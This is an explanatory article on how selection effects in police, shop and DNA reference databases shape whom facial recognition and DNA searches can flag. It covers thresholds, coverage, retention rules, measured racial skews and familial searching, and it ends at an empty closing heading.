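# Selection effects in the reference databases of AI enforcement systems

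## What a reference database is and how a system uses it to flag people

Police forces, shops and government agencies use software that identifies people by searching stored records for close matches to new data, such as a face from a security camera or DNA from a crime scene. The stored records make up the *reference database*, also called the *gallery*. A search can return only people whose records are in the gallery, so the reasons for storing some people's records and not others' also limit whom the software can flag. In policing, the usual reason for storing a record is an arrest.

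In statistics, a *selection effect* is a distortion caused by how the data were collected. An arrest record reflects what a person did, but also where the police were patrolling, whom they stopped and what the public told them. The same factors determine whose photographs are in a gallery of arrest photographs, so they affect every search of it. How much they matter depends on how a search works in practice.

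### A face search from start to finish

Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a phone, and nobody recognises him. In the UK, the police will often take a still from the footage and search it against the Police National Database (PND), which the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, provides to every force. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the database's face-matching software traces the PND to an inquiry that followed the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 and recommended a national view of what each local force knew. The database went live in 2011. It now holds about 19 million custody images, which are police photographs of people detained at a station, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. Forces have only recently begun searching it this often. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) gives 3,360 searches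 for 2014 and 85,000 for 2022.

Searching a stored image after the event is *retrospective* facial recognition. *Live* facial recognition scans passers-by in real time.

The still from the shop is the *probe*, the new image that a trained operator uploads for the software to search for. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face in the image, converts its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that template with the stored ones, giving each pair a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring images as a ranked *candidate list*, with the best match at rank 1. On the PND, the list has at most 50 results, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025).

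A person is *enrolled* if the gallery holds a record of them that the software can search, so having a photograph on file isn't enough by itself. By the Commissioner's figures, only about 16 million of the 19 million custody images are searchable, and a software fault in Scotland made some custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 too small for searches to use. Nobody knows how many people the 16 million images show, since police often hold several photographs of one person.

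Someone will always be the closest match to the phone thief, even if the thief isn't in the gallery. The usual remedy is a *threshold*, a minimum score below which the software drops a candidate.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the PND's software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which shows the effect of moving the threshold. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to a gallery of about 180,000 real custody images, then searched the gallery using other photographs of them, including selfies. In these *mated* searches, the person in the probe is enrolled. For the *non-mated* searches, the laboratory first removed the volunteer's own photograph from the gallery, so any result was a mistake. The *true positive identification rate*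 (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches. With one, the results were:

| Threshold | FPIR (strangers returned) | TPIR (right person returned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
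| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed about one in twelve enrolled people and never returned the wrong person. When the threshold was lowered to 0.70, it missed almost nobody but returned the wrong person for about a third of the people who weren't in the gallery.

Neither column applies directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike the average still from a shop camera, and the PND's gallery is some ninety times larger. A larger gallery produces more false matches at the same *false match rate*, the chance that a single comparison of two different people scores as a match. If that rate were one in a million, searching 16 million images for someone who isn't among them would produce 16 false matches on average.

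The police have not disclosed which threshold they use. The Home Office says the TPIR in this test is over 99 percent at the operational setting, which would place the threshold at about 0.80 or lower. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in 2024 because the software was making more false matches for some groups than for others. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. The percentages include both correct and incorrect potential matches, so they don't show whether the forces lost good leads or bad ones.

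The operator then checks the candidates by eye and may reject them all. Some are easy to reject. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives the example of software proposing a young Black woman with a full head of hair as a match for an older, bald white man, because the numbers describing the two faces happen to be close. If the operator accepts a candidate, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Under police rules, a match is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, not evidence of identity.

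Police practice sometimes falls short of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting. Wilding describes a man whom South Wales Police wrongly arrested although he was 32nd on the candidate list. The force later paid him damages.

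Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the PND in 2023–24 and got 57 leads, about 1.5 percent. The system could still have a TPIR of over 99 percent, because the TPIR counts only searches for people who are enrolled. A search can fail because the person isn't in the gallery, the image is too blurred, or the operator rejects the correct match. Police Scotland does not collect the data needed to tell these causes apart.

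### Training data and reference data

People arguing about bias in facial recognition often confuse two sets of photographs. *Training data* are the images a developer used to teach an algorithm to compare faces, before any police force used it. *Reference data* are the photographs in the gallery. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide for the public, gives the standard example of a problem with training data, which is that software trained on too few pictures of Black people may misidentify Black people more often. The developer can fix this by training the software on more pictures of Black people, without changing anyone's record in the gallery.

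The Home Office replaced the PND's search algorithm in 2021, and tests the following year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, Wilding and Boffey report. The new algorithm still could not find a thief whom the police had never photographed, because he was not in the PND. Finding him would require searching a different gallery. Under the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*, police can request searches of passport and immigration photographs. The passport database holds images of over 45 million people, including any thief who has a passport but has never been arrested.

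Training data affect how well the software compares two faces, and reference data limit whom it can identify. But the National Physical Laboratory notes that the make-up of a reference gallery can also affect which groups get more false positives.

### Three forms of reference data

DNA databases work much like face databases. A laboratory derives a profile from a crime-scene sample, and software compares it with stored profiles. DNA databases also grow through enforcement. *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (Kimery, 2026) reports a Georgetown estimate that US immigration authorities submitted nearly 920,000 profiles to the national criminal database in 2025.

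Lists of named people are different because somebody picks each entry. A *watchlist* is a smaller reference database for one purpose. Before a live facial recognition operation in England or Wales, the police list the people they want to find, such as suspects or missing children, and they delete the list when the operation ends. A camera films the crowd, the software compares each face with the list, and officers get an alert when a score passes the threshold. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) explains that forces generally take the photographs from custody images, so a watchlist is selected from a database that is itself a selection. The matching can still be very accurate. By POST's figures, only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 pointed to the wrong person, but that number doesn't measure how officers chose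 the names. A gang list works similarly without the camera. It names people whom officers believe to belong to a gang, and an officer who checks a name during a stop sees the entry.

Predictive policing software uses the times and locations of past incidents to forecast where crime is likely next, which guides where patrols go. The system flags a street, without a probe face or candidate list, and people come to police attention because they are there. Much depends on how an incident got into the records. A *reported* incident is one that a member of the public brought to the police, such as a burglary that the householder phoned in. A *discovered* incident is on record because police were present, such as drug possession that an officer found by searching someone's pockets.

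One database can hold more than one of these forms. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *National Enquiries* (2026) describes PND searches by person, object, location and event, across records of custody, crime, intelligence, domestic abuse and child abuse.

### A survey that questions only people under arrest

A made-up survey shows how a selection effect arises even when every record is accurate. A town has 50,000 adults in the north and 50,000 in the south, and 5,000 in each half use illegal drugs. The police patrol the north much more heavily. Over a year they arrest 10 percent of the drug users in the north, 2 percent of those in the south, and 1 percent of everyone else in each half. A researcher studying drug use then interviews everyone arrested, and they all answer honestly.

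The researcher meets 1,500 people, of whom 600, or 40 percent, use drugs. The true figure for the town is 10 percent. Of those 600 users, 500 come from the north, so drug use looks like a northern problem although the two halves are identical. Interviewing arrested people for another ten years would not help, since they would be selected in the same way.

Suppose the police photograph everyone they arrest and add the photographs to a gallery. *Coverage* is the share of a group that is in the gallery. Suppose that coverage of drug users is 10 percent in the north and 2 percent in the south. If a camera later films a drug user committing some other offence, a northerner is five times as likely as a southerner to be in the gallery, however good the software is.

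Another gap in the police records is that they show whether someone carried drugs only if an officer searched them. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is known only for people whom somebody checked. The 9,400 users whom nobody arrested look the same in these records as people who have never used drugs.

If a police chief sends even more patrols north because of the arrest figures, a larger share of next year's arrests will be in the north, which may seem to confirm the decision. When software makes the decision instead, this is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's output changes the data that later determine its output.

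### Entry, search, enforcement action, new record

In databases of people, the process has four steps. A person's record enters the database, a search returns it, and officers act on the result, for instance by making an arrest. The action then creates a new record, which later searches can return.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in 2021 after someone had attacked him on a night out. They released him with no further action but kept his custody photograph on file. Thames Valley Police later ran a search with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city Choudhury had never visited, and the software matched the footage to that photograph. In January 2026 officers handcuffed him at his parents' home, held him for close to ten hours, and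 took a second photograph. The force conceded to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but maintained that it rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a record can stay on file after police drop the suspicion that led to it, and that a mistaken match can add a record just as a correct one can.

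In a single round of enforcement, selection effects can influence who gets into a database, whom a search can then find, and whom it flags by mistake. They can also build up over repeated rounds, because the records created in one round become the reference database for the next. A skew that grows this way needs different tests and corrections from one that stays constant from year to year.

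## How people enter reference databases and how long they stay

The evidence needed to put someone in a reference database varies widely. An arresting officer needs grounds for suspicion, while a company that copies photographs from the web needs no reason to pick one person over another.

### Arrest

When UK police arrest someone, custody staff usually take the photograph before anyone has decided whether to bring a charge. The arresting officer therefore decides, in effect, whose face goes on file, on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. Some people on file were never suspects. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the Police National Database (PND) holds pictures of many innocent people from England and Wales, including victims and witnesses.

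In the United States, legislatures decide who must give a DNA sample. *The Racial Composition of Forensic DNA Databases* (Murphy and Tong, 2020) reports that almost all states take DNA after a conviction for a felony or a sexual misdemeanour, several add other misdemeanours, and some take it at arrest. The earliest databases often held only convicted felons. By September 2018 the national database had 13.5 million offender profiles and nearly 3.3 million arrestee profiles. Officials do not always collect the samples the law requires. Murphy and Tong cite a newspaper's estimate that up to 10,000 eligible samples went uncollected in the county around Cleveland, Ohio.

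Immigration detention has become another large route into reference databases, and detainees need not be suspected of any crime. By the Georgetown estimate, US immigration authorities submitted nearly 920,000 profiles in 2025, equal to more than 5 percent of all the profiles of known people that the national database held in 2018.

### Licences, passports and the open web

The police can request searches of the photographs people supply to get passports. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* notes that the UK government's Crime and Policing Bill could also let police use driving licence photographs for facial recognition, though the Home Office denied any such plan. In the US, immigration agents use a phone app that draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2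 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have pulled images from these databases while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

Galleries like these have a different selection effect. They leave out people who never applied for the document, and they include applicants whether or not they have broken the law.

Software adds some people to reference databases automatically. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) holds 35 million illegal images and videos from devices that police have seized. When the software detects a face in a new file, it enrols the face, and officers use the results to identify victims as well as abusers.

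Clearview AI, an American company, built the largest known gallery by *scraping*, or copying images from websites in bulk. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* gives 40 billion images for November 2023 and 50 billion some months later. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* gives over 60 billion when US Customs and Border Protection signed up in February 2026, and the company's description in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* now gives more than 70 billion. That is more than eight images for every person alive, but the total doesn't show how many people are in the gallery, because someone with twenty years of tagged holiday pictures may appear hundreds of times and someone who avoids the internet may not appear at all.

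Arrest photographs can also enter a database through scraping. *Clearview AI*, an older company profile in a police trade directory, lists online mugshots and criminal databases among the company's sources, along with social media and news sites. A police force that deletes an arrest photograph has no control over copies that have already been scraped. Regulators have tried to act on the copies directly. The company is contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator and argues that an order to delete the data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

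### Gang lists

Gang lists depend on individual officers' judgement more than any of these. CalGang is a database that police forces across California share, and in November 2015 it named more than 150,000 people as gang members or their associates. An officer could generally enter someone as a member if the person met two criteria from a list of ten, and no conviction or arrest was necessary. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) counted how often officers relied on each one:

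| Criterion | Share of first entries |
|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% |
| Has gang tattoos | 43% |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 30% |
| Seen wearing gang dress | 25% |
| Interview on entering jail (enough by itself) | 24% |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 11% |
| Seen displaying gang symbols or hand signs | 7% |
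| Named by a reliable informant | 6% |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% |

Under these rules a teenager could qualify by standing with a listed neighbour on a street that the police regarded as gang territory. Critics whom the auditor cites similarly argued that young people in areas with many gangs may find it hard to avoid meeting the criteria. Adding a person to the database also makes it easier to add their friends.

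The auditor checked the paperwork at four agencies. For 100 people in the database, officers had recorded 563 criteria, and the agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of them, or 23 percent. The available evidence did not justify including 13 of the 100 people. In Sonoma County, officers had listed a man for admitting gang membership in his jail interview and for an arrest "consistent with gang activity." According to the interview notes, he had denied being in a gang and asked to be housed with the general jail population, and the arrest was for resisting arrest. An electronic search of the whole database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when they were entered, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members." These are presumably typing errors that nobody had caught.

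The auditor found four appeal cases in which expert opinion on gang membership relied on CalGang, and three agencies that had used it for employment or military screening. Police, however, told the auditor that a listing matters little because CalGang only points officers to other documents. The Sonoma County sheriff's office rejected the auditor's findings.

### Shop watchlists

Shops can build a watchlist without any police involvement. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a facial recognition system it ran from 2012 to 2020. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest." Its own staff had identified most of them, believing that they had stolen or tried to steal from a store, and some came from police notices. Security staff used images from store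 cameras, pictures taken on their own phones, and photographs of driving licences or video monitors. The company trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible."

Nobody outside the company checked whether the suspicion was right. For most enrolled people, the system's instructions to staff were to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid's choice of stores for facial recognition was itself a source of selection. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they weren't. Stores in these areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as the company's other stores. Rite Aid had favoured "urban" stores and those on public transport routes, and the FTC alleged that it never considered how this would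 affect minority customers.

Rite Aid settled, so no court has tested the facial recognition allegations at trial, and the company said in a statement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them. Under the settlement, the FTC barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

### How long records stay

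People who enter a database by any of these routes may later be removed, so the removal rules are a second source of selection.

Scotland deletes more than England and Wales do. If a court acquits someone who has no previous conviction, Police Scotland removes the photograph from its own system and from the PND once prosecutors notify the force. If the person has a previous conviction, the force keeps the newest picture. An acquitted person may therefore stay in the gallery because of a conviction from years earlier. The force may not always follow this rule, because the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found no system for identifying biometric data that the force should delete.

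In England and Wales, police have kept many photographs of people who were never convicted, despite a 2012 High Court ruling that this was unlawful. Nobody knows how many. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's review mentions hundreds of thousands, while Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in February 2023 that there were "probably several million," according to Computer Weekly. Three million would be about one in six of the PND's 19 million custody images. Alvi Choudhury, the software engineer whom police wrongly arrested for a burglary in Milton Keynes, was in the gallery because police had kept such a photograph.

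The same arrests can produce quite different galleries depending on whether police keep every photograph or delete those of people who are cleared. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, none with a previous conviction, and courts convict 600 from the first but only 300 from the second, because officers there acted on weaker evidence. If the police keep every photograph, each neighbourhood supplies half the gallery, despite the weaker evidence in the second. If they delete the photographs of everyone who was cleared, the second neighbourhood supplies only a third.

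CalGang must delete a record after five years, but the five years start again whenever an officer adds a new criterion. A person whom officers stop every summer in the same park never reaches the limit, while a former associate who has moved to a quiet suburb probably does. The rule still removed many people. Removals exceeded additions in every year from 2011, and in 2014 the database lost about 35,000 people and gained 17,600. The auditor also found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were set beyond the five-year limit, including over 250 whose dates were more than a century away.

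Rite Aid's general practice, by the FTC's account, was to keep enrolment images indefinitely.

### Records that a search can't use

A photograph can stay on file and still be useless, like the undersized Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says they make up a "sizeable portion" of the images, without giving a number, and warns that enlarging them may not restore the detail lost to compression.

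A man whom Police Scotland photographed for the first time in 2021 may be missing from every UK force's face searches, while one whom Greater Manchester Police photographed the same week is probably searchable. The first man's record still appears complete to anyone who looks it up by name.

In 2023–24, Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches, of which 81, or 2 percent, produced a match. The match rate was far higher for the child abuse database (24 of 193 searches) than for the PND (57 of 3,813), although the 24 may include some checks of images rather than identifications. The unsearchable photographs could explain part of the low PND figure, but the force's data can't separate them from the other reasons a search fails. The low figure may also reflect how the force defines a match. Nationally, 14 percent of PND searches produced a potential match even under the stricter threshold of 2024, which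 suggests that the Scottish figure counts only leads that passed a human check.

According to an FTC guidance note, one of Rite Aid's vendors warned that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." The company allegedly kept using blurry images taken in low light, and these stayed searchable.

### A group's share as a product

For a database that grows through arrests, the steps multiply. Suppose each offender commits one offence. The number of a group's offenders in the database is then

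*people in the group × share who offend × chance of arrest given an offence × chance that the police keep the record*

and the group's share of the database is this number divided by the total for all groups. If some photographs are unusable, a further factor goes on the end.

In the town with two identical halves, a year of arrests puts 500 drug users from the north on file and 100 from the south. If the police then keep 80 percent of the northern records and 40 percent of the southern ones, because more northerners have an earlier conviction on file, the database holds 400 northern users and 40 southern ones. The fivefold difference in arrests and the twofold difference in retention multiply to a tenfold difference in the database, even though drug use is the same in both halves.

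The database alone isn't enough to determine why one group has more records per head than another. If a group has 2.5 times as many, it might offend 2.5 times as often, or it might offend equally often and face 2.5 times the chance of arrest. Smaller differences could also multiply to 2.5, such as 1.25 times the offending rate, 1.6 times the chance of arrest and 1.25 times the chance of its records being kept. *Racial Disparities in Databanking DNA Profiles*, which uses California as its main example, argues that successive steps in the criminal justice system create and magnify racial disparities, and considers how the stage at which police take the DNA affects them.

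The product leaves out people arrested for offences they didn't commit. If officers arrest more innocent people where patrols are heavier, those records add to the skew for reasons unrelated to offending.

The other complication is repeat offending. If someone commits *n* offences, each with the same independent chance *a* of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. At the town's rates of 10 percent and 2 percent, a person who commits ten offences has a 65 percent chance of an arrest in the north and an 18 percent chance in the south, so the ratio between the two areas falls from 5 to about 3.6. After fifty offences the chances are over 99 percent and 64 percent. A gallery that never deletes anything will therefore eventually include most of the very prolific offenders, wherever they live, and the skew is worst among people who offend only occasionally.

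### Measured composition by race

Earlier scholars who wanted the racial make-up of American DNA databases had to assume it or estimate it with simplified formulas. Murphy and Tong asked the states for it, and in 2018 they sent public records requests to all fifty. Twenty-eight replied, and seven disclosed some or all of the figures, covering 5.6 million profiles, about a third of the national database. The Black share of the DNA database was at least double the Black share of the population in all seven:

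| State | Black share of population | Black share of DNA database | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6.5% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Florida | 17% | 35% | 2.1 |
| Indiana | 9.8% | 26% | 2.7 |
| Maine | 1.6% | 3.9% | 2.4 |
| Nevada | 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| South Dakota | 2.4% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Texas | 12.8% | 29.1% | 2.3 |

When the states' disclosed profiles are pooled, 23.6 percent come from Black people, who make up 13.4 percent of the US population. That ratio, 1.8, is lower than the ratio in any single state, mostly because California supplies so many of the profiles and has relatively few Black residents. Other groups' shares of the profiles are also far from their population shares. Native Americans are 9 percent of South Dakota's population and 22 percent of its database, and Asian people are nearly 15 percent of California's population and under 1 percent of its database.

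Maine is the only one of the seven states that doesn't take DNA at arrest, and its ratio is in the middle of the range. If arrests were much more skewed than convictions, Maine's ratio would probably be lower. But Maine is a single small state with very few Black residents, so its ratio is weak evidence.

Murphy and Tong had to estimate the racial makeup of the national database. They looked up which events trigger DNA collection in each state, counted those events by race over a year, and weighted the states by their contributions to the national database. They estimated that the database is 34 percent Black and that about 2.26 percent of Black Americans give DNA each year, two and a half times the white rate. The 34 percent figure comes from their model, although their introduction attributes it to the "disclosed" database and people who quote the article may repeat this.

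The estimate is the less reliable of the two. Where a state published no suitable arrest or conviction data, it uses prison admissions or the racial make-up of the state's prisons in 2010. It also sometimes counts arrests instead of people, so a person with two arrests in a year could appear twice. That would overstate the share of any group whose members the police arrest repeatedly. It also means that multiplying 2.26 percent by ten does not give the share of Black Americans who join the database in a decade.

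The racial labels come from the agencies, and some are plainly unreliable. Florida classed 2.4 percent of its profiles as Hispanic, though 26 percent of its residents are. Nevada reported no Hispanic figure. Some Hispanic people must therefore be recorded under other labels, most likely white, so the white figures are less reliable than the Black ones.

CalGang was more racially skewed than any of the DNA databases. Its entries were 64.9 percent Hispanic, 20.5 percent Black and 8.2 percent white, and the Black share was about three times that of California's population. The auditor considered CalGang's data too unreliable for precise figures, but the kinds of errors it found are unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

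Counts like these are rare because the databases often don't hold the information. The FBI's national DNA database stores no names or demographic details, a choice that followed privacy advocates' advice in the early 1990s. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner could not establish whether any group is over-represented in Scotland's DNA database, because the nearly 30-year-old system was not designed to record ethnicity. The American figures describe 2018, before the surge in immigration profiles, which has probably changed the mix of people in the database.

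## Whom a search can correctly identify

Only people on a watchlist can be correctly matched to it. Essex Police, the force for a county north-east of London, tell the public that "unless you are on the watchlist you cannot be matched." This isn't strictly true, because the force has had a few false alerts.

### The coverage relation

When police search an image from a crime, the chance that the search correctly identifies the offender is

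*chance that a usable image exists × coverage × TPIR*

Suppose that in each of two groups, 1,000 people commit one offence each. Cameras capture a usable image in half the cases, and the software has a TPIR of 95 percent. The only difference is that the gallery holds 60 percent of the offenders in group A and 20 percent of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
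| Left a usable image | 500 | 500 |
| Also in the gallery | 300 | 100 |
| Also returned by the search | 285 | 95 |

The groups offend equally, but the search identifies three times as many offenders from group A. An estimate of the groups' relative offending based on these identifications would equal the ratio of their coverages. Better software wouldn't change the three-to-one ratio of identifications, since even a perfect TPIR would give 300 and 100.

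The multiplication is valid only if offenders who leave a usable image are as likely to be in the gallery as those who don't, which may not be true. A shop with good cameras may also report more thieves, so the thieves it films may be more likely to have an arrest on file. The share of cases with a usable image can also differ between groups. If cameras in group B's neighbourhoods captured a usable image in only a quarter of cases, the search would find about 48 of its offenders, and the ratio would be six to one.

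### What enrolment does to a person

In May 2005 Denmark began letting police take DNA from anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, which is roughly an American felony. Until then the database had covered suspects in a few very serious crimes, and only when the profile was essential to the investigation. The share of charged men added to the database rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October.

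Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used this change as a natural experiment. Police choose whom to enrol, so comparing enrolled offenders with unenrolled ones would mislead. But men charged in the spring of 2005 and men charged that autumn differed mainly in the date of the charge, and the later date made enrolment far more likely. The economists studied 66,911 charges against men aged 18 to 30 from the two years on each side of the reform, leaving out the summer of 2005, when staff holidays had delayed the new collection kits. The men charged after the reform had fewer new convictions. Since the reform had raised the share enrolled by only about 35 percentage points, the economists in effect divided the difference in convictions by 0.35 to get the effect of enrolment on men whom police enrolled because of the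 reform.

Enrolment cut the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points from a base of about 15 percent, a fall of 42 percent. The effect after three years was smaller, at 4.7 points from a base of 37.5 percent, and only marginally significant. It may have faded partly because men who were not enrolled at first entered the database when they reoffended.

Enrolment should change both how often a man offends and how often police catch him, and convictions reflect both effects. Anker and colleagues separated the two by timing. Police could expect to wait about four weeks for the laboratory to process a crime-scene sample, so a charge within three weeks of the offence almost certainly didn't come from a database match. A fall in these quick charges means the men were offending less. Slower charges reflect both effects, so the difference between the changes in quick and slower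 charges gives the effect on detection. Police identified the offender 3 to 4 percentage points more often if he was in the database, against a baseline of about 40 percent. Over three years, each 1 percent rise in the chance of being caught reduced crime by an estimated 2.7 percent.

Young men in the database also spent more time in education, and older men spent about four more months in work over the next four years. The crime estimates held up under several checks, including tests of fake reforms in other years, which showed no effect. But the reform changed database enrolment for only about a third of the men charged, and the economists warn that the results don't extend to the whole population. The men also knew they were in the database because they had given a sample, whereas a photograph that a company copies from a website can't deter someone who doesn't know about it.

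The Danish figures suggest that even a three-to-one skew in coverage would barely change total arrests, because most solved crimes are solved without a database. If enrolment adds 3.5 points to a 40 percent chance of detection, a group with 60 percent coverage has an overall chance of about 42.1 percent, and a group with 20 percent coverage about 40.7 percent. The skew would show in the cases that only a search can solve, and the number of searches is growing.

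Suppose enrolment deters people, cutting offending by 42 percent among those enrolled in both groups of the example. Of the 600 enrolled people in group A, 348 still offend, and the 400 unenrolled bring the total to 748 offenders. Group B has 116 plus 800, or 916. The search now identifies 165 people from group A and 55 from group B. Group A still appears to have three times as many offenders as group B, although it now has fewer.

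### Reaching people through their relatives

Police can find someone who isn't in a DNA database through a relative who is. In *familial searching*, a laboratory looks for a stored profile that doesn't match the crime-scene profile but resembles it closely enough to suggest that it belongs to a parent, child or sibling of the person who left the DNA. Detectives then investigate the family. In 2010 this led Los Angeles police to Lonnie Franklin Jr., the serial killer known as the Grim Sleeper, whose son's profile was in California's database.

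Familial searching extends a database's skew to people who have never been arrested. Suppose a state has enrolled 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, and everyone has four close relatives. If enrolment were independent within families, 34 percent of the first group would have a close relative in the database, against 8 percent of the second. The ratio falls slightly, from 5 to 4.4, but the gap grows from 8 percentage points to about 27. Enrolment does run in families, so the true shares would be lower. *Family Ties* (Greely et al., 2006) estimated that familial searching in the US could reach a share of Black Americans more than four times as large as the share of white Americans.

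Maryland and the District of Columbia forbid familial searching of their databases, while other states allow it for serious crimes. In New York, two Black men without convictions, each with a brother in the state database, challenged the rules that permit familial searches. The state's highest court upheld the rules in October 2023.

*Genetic genealogy* searches databases of ancestry-test results. These tests read hundreds of thousands of points on the genome, compared with about twenty in a police profile, so they can detect relatives as distant as third cousins, who share great-great-grandparents. Investigators upload genetic data from a crime-scene sample to a site that accepts such results, find distant cousins, and build family trees until they reach a plausible suspect, whose DNA they then test directly. Californian investigators used the method in 2018 to find Joseph DeAngelo, the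 Golden State Killer.

In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million customers of one genetic testing company and projected that about 60 percent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. A database holding only 2 percent of a population would give nearly everyone in that population such a match. About three quarters of the customers were mainly of northern European ancestry, and they were about 30 percent more likely to have a useful match than customers of mainly sub-Saharan African ancestry. People join these databases by buying a test, so the skew is the opposite of that in an arrest database.

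The two skews don't cancel out, because police use the databases for different cases. Under a 2019 US Justice Department policy, federal investigators generally use genealogy only for murders, sexual assaults and unidentified remains, and only after a search of the criminal database has failed. In those cases genealogy tends to find the people an arrest database misses, but it plays no part in an ordinary burglary. Consent also limits who can be found. Since 2019 GEDmatch, the site used in the DeAngelo case, has left customers out of police searches for violent criminals unless they opt in. The method has spread despite these limits. Sweden gave its police a legal basis for it in July 2025. In the US that month, Bryan Kohberger, whom the FBI had traced partly through genealogy, pleaded guilty to murdering four Idaho students.

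### The Essex field test

The TPIR can also differ between groups with the same coverage. Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight, and later commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey published the results on 12 March 2026.

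Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the Corsight system correctly identified 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist at Essex Police's usual threshold of 55, on a scale of 1 to 100. The system identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, reports that the system identified about ten more Black people than white people for every 100 of each who passed the camera.

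False alerts were rare, with six people misidentified. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and the Cambridge report judged this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each of the six had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more would be Black about 4 percent of the time. Jennings nonetheless records no disparity in incorrect identifications. Six people are too few to settle whether there was one.

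A second test found a difference in the same direction, but it was less clear. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of 401 volunteers walking through police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. At threshold 55 the overall TPIR was 89 percent, ranging from 86 percent for white men to 94 percent for Black men. The laboratory judged the variation not statistically significant.

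The laboratory tested whether six combinations of ethnicity and sex differed overall. Taken alone, the gap between Black men and white men is about three times its standard error, which would usually count as significant. But it is the widest of fifteen possible gaps, and more Black volunteers came on the day when the system worked best, so some of the gap may be due to the weather or the street. The laboratory's result weakly supports the Cambridge finding.

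The difference between 89 and 50.7 percent is harder to explain. The laboratory's volunteers walked on bright summer days, with instructions not to look down at their phones, and their reference photographs were taken the same day. The Cambridge actors walked past in February. Evidence from an ordinary deployment is closer to the Cambridge figure. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police reran the footage at a threshold of 40. The live system had produced five alerts, one of them wrong, and the rerun produced four more. Officers who compared the pictures thought the new alerts probably showed people on the watchlist. If they were right, the live system had identified four of at least eight people on the watchlist who walked past. The sample is tiny and leaves out anyone the software missed at both settings.

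### Why correct matches raise a separate fairness question

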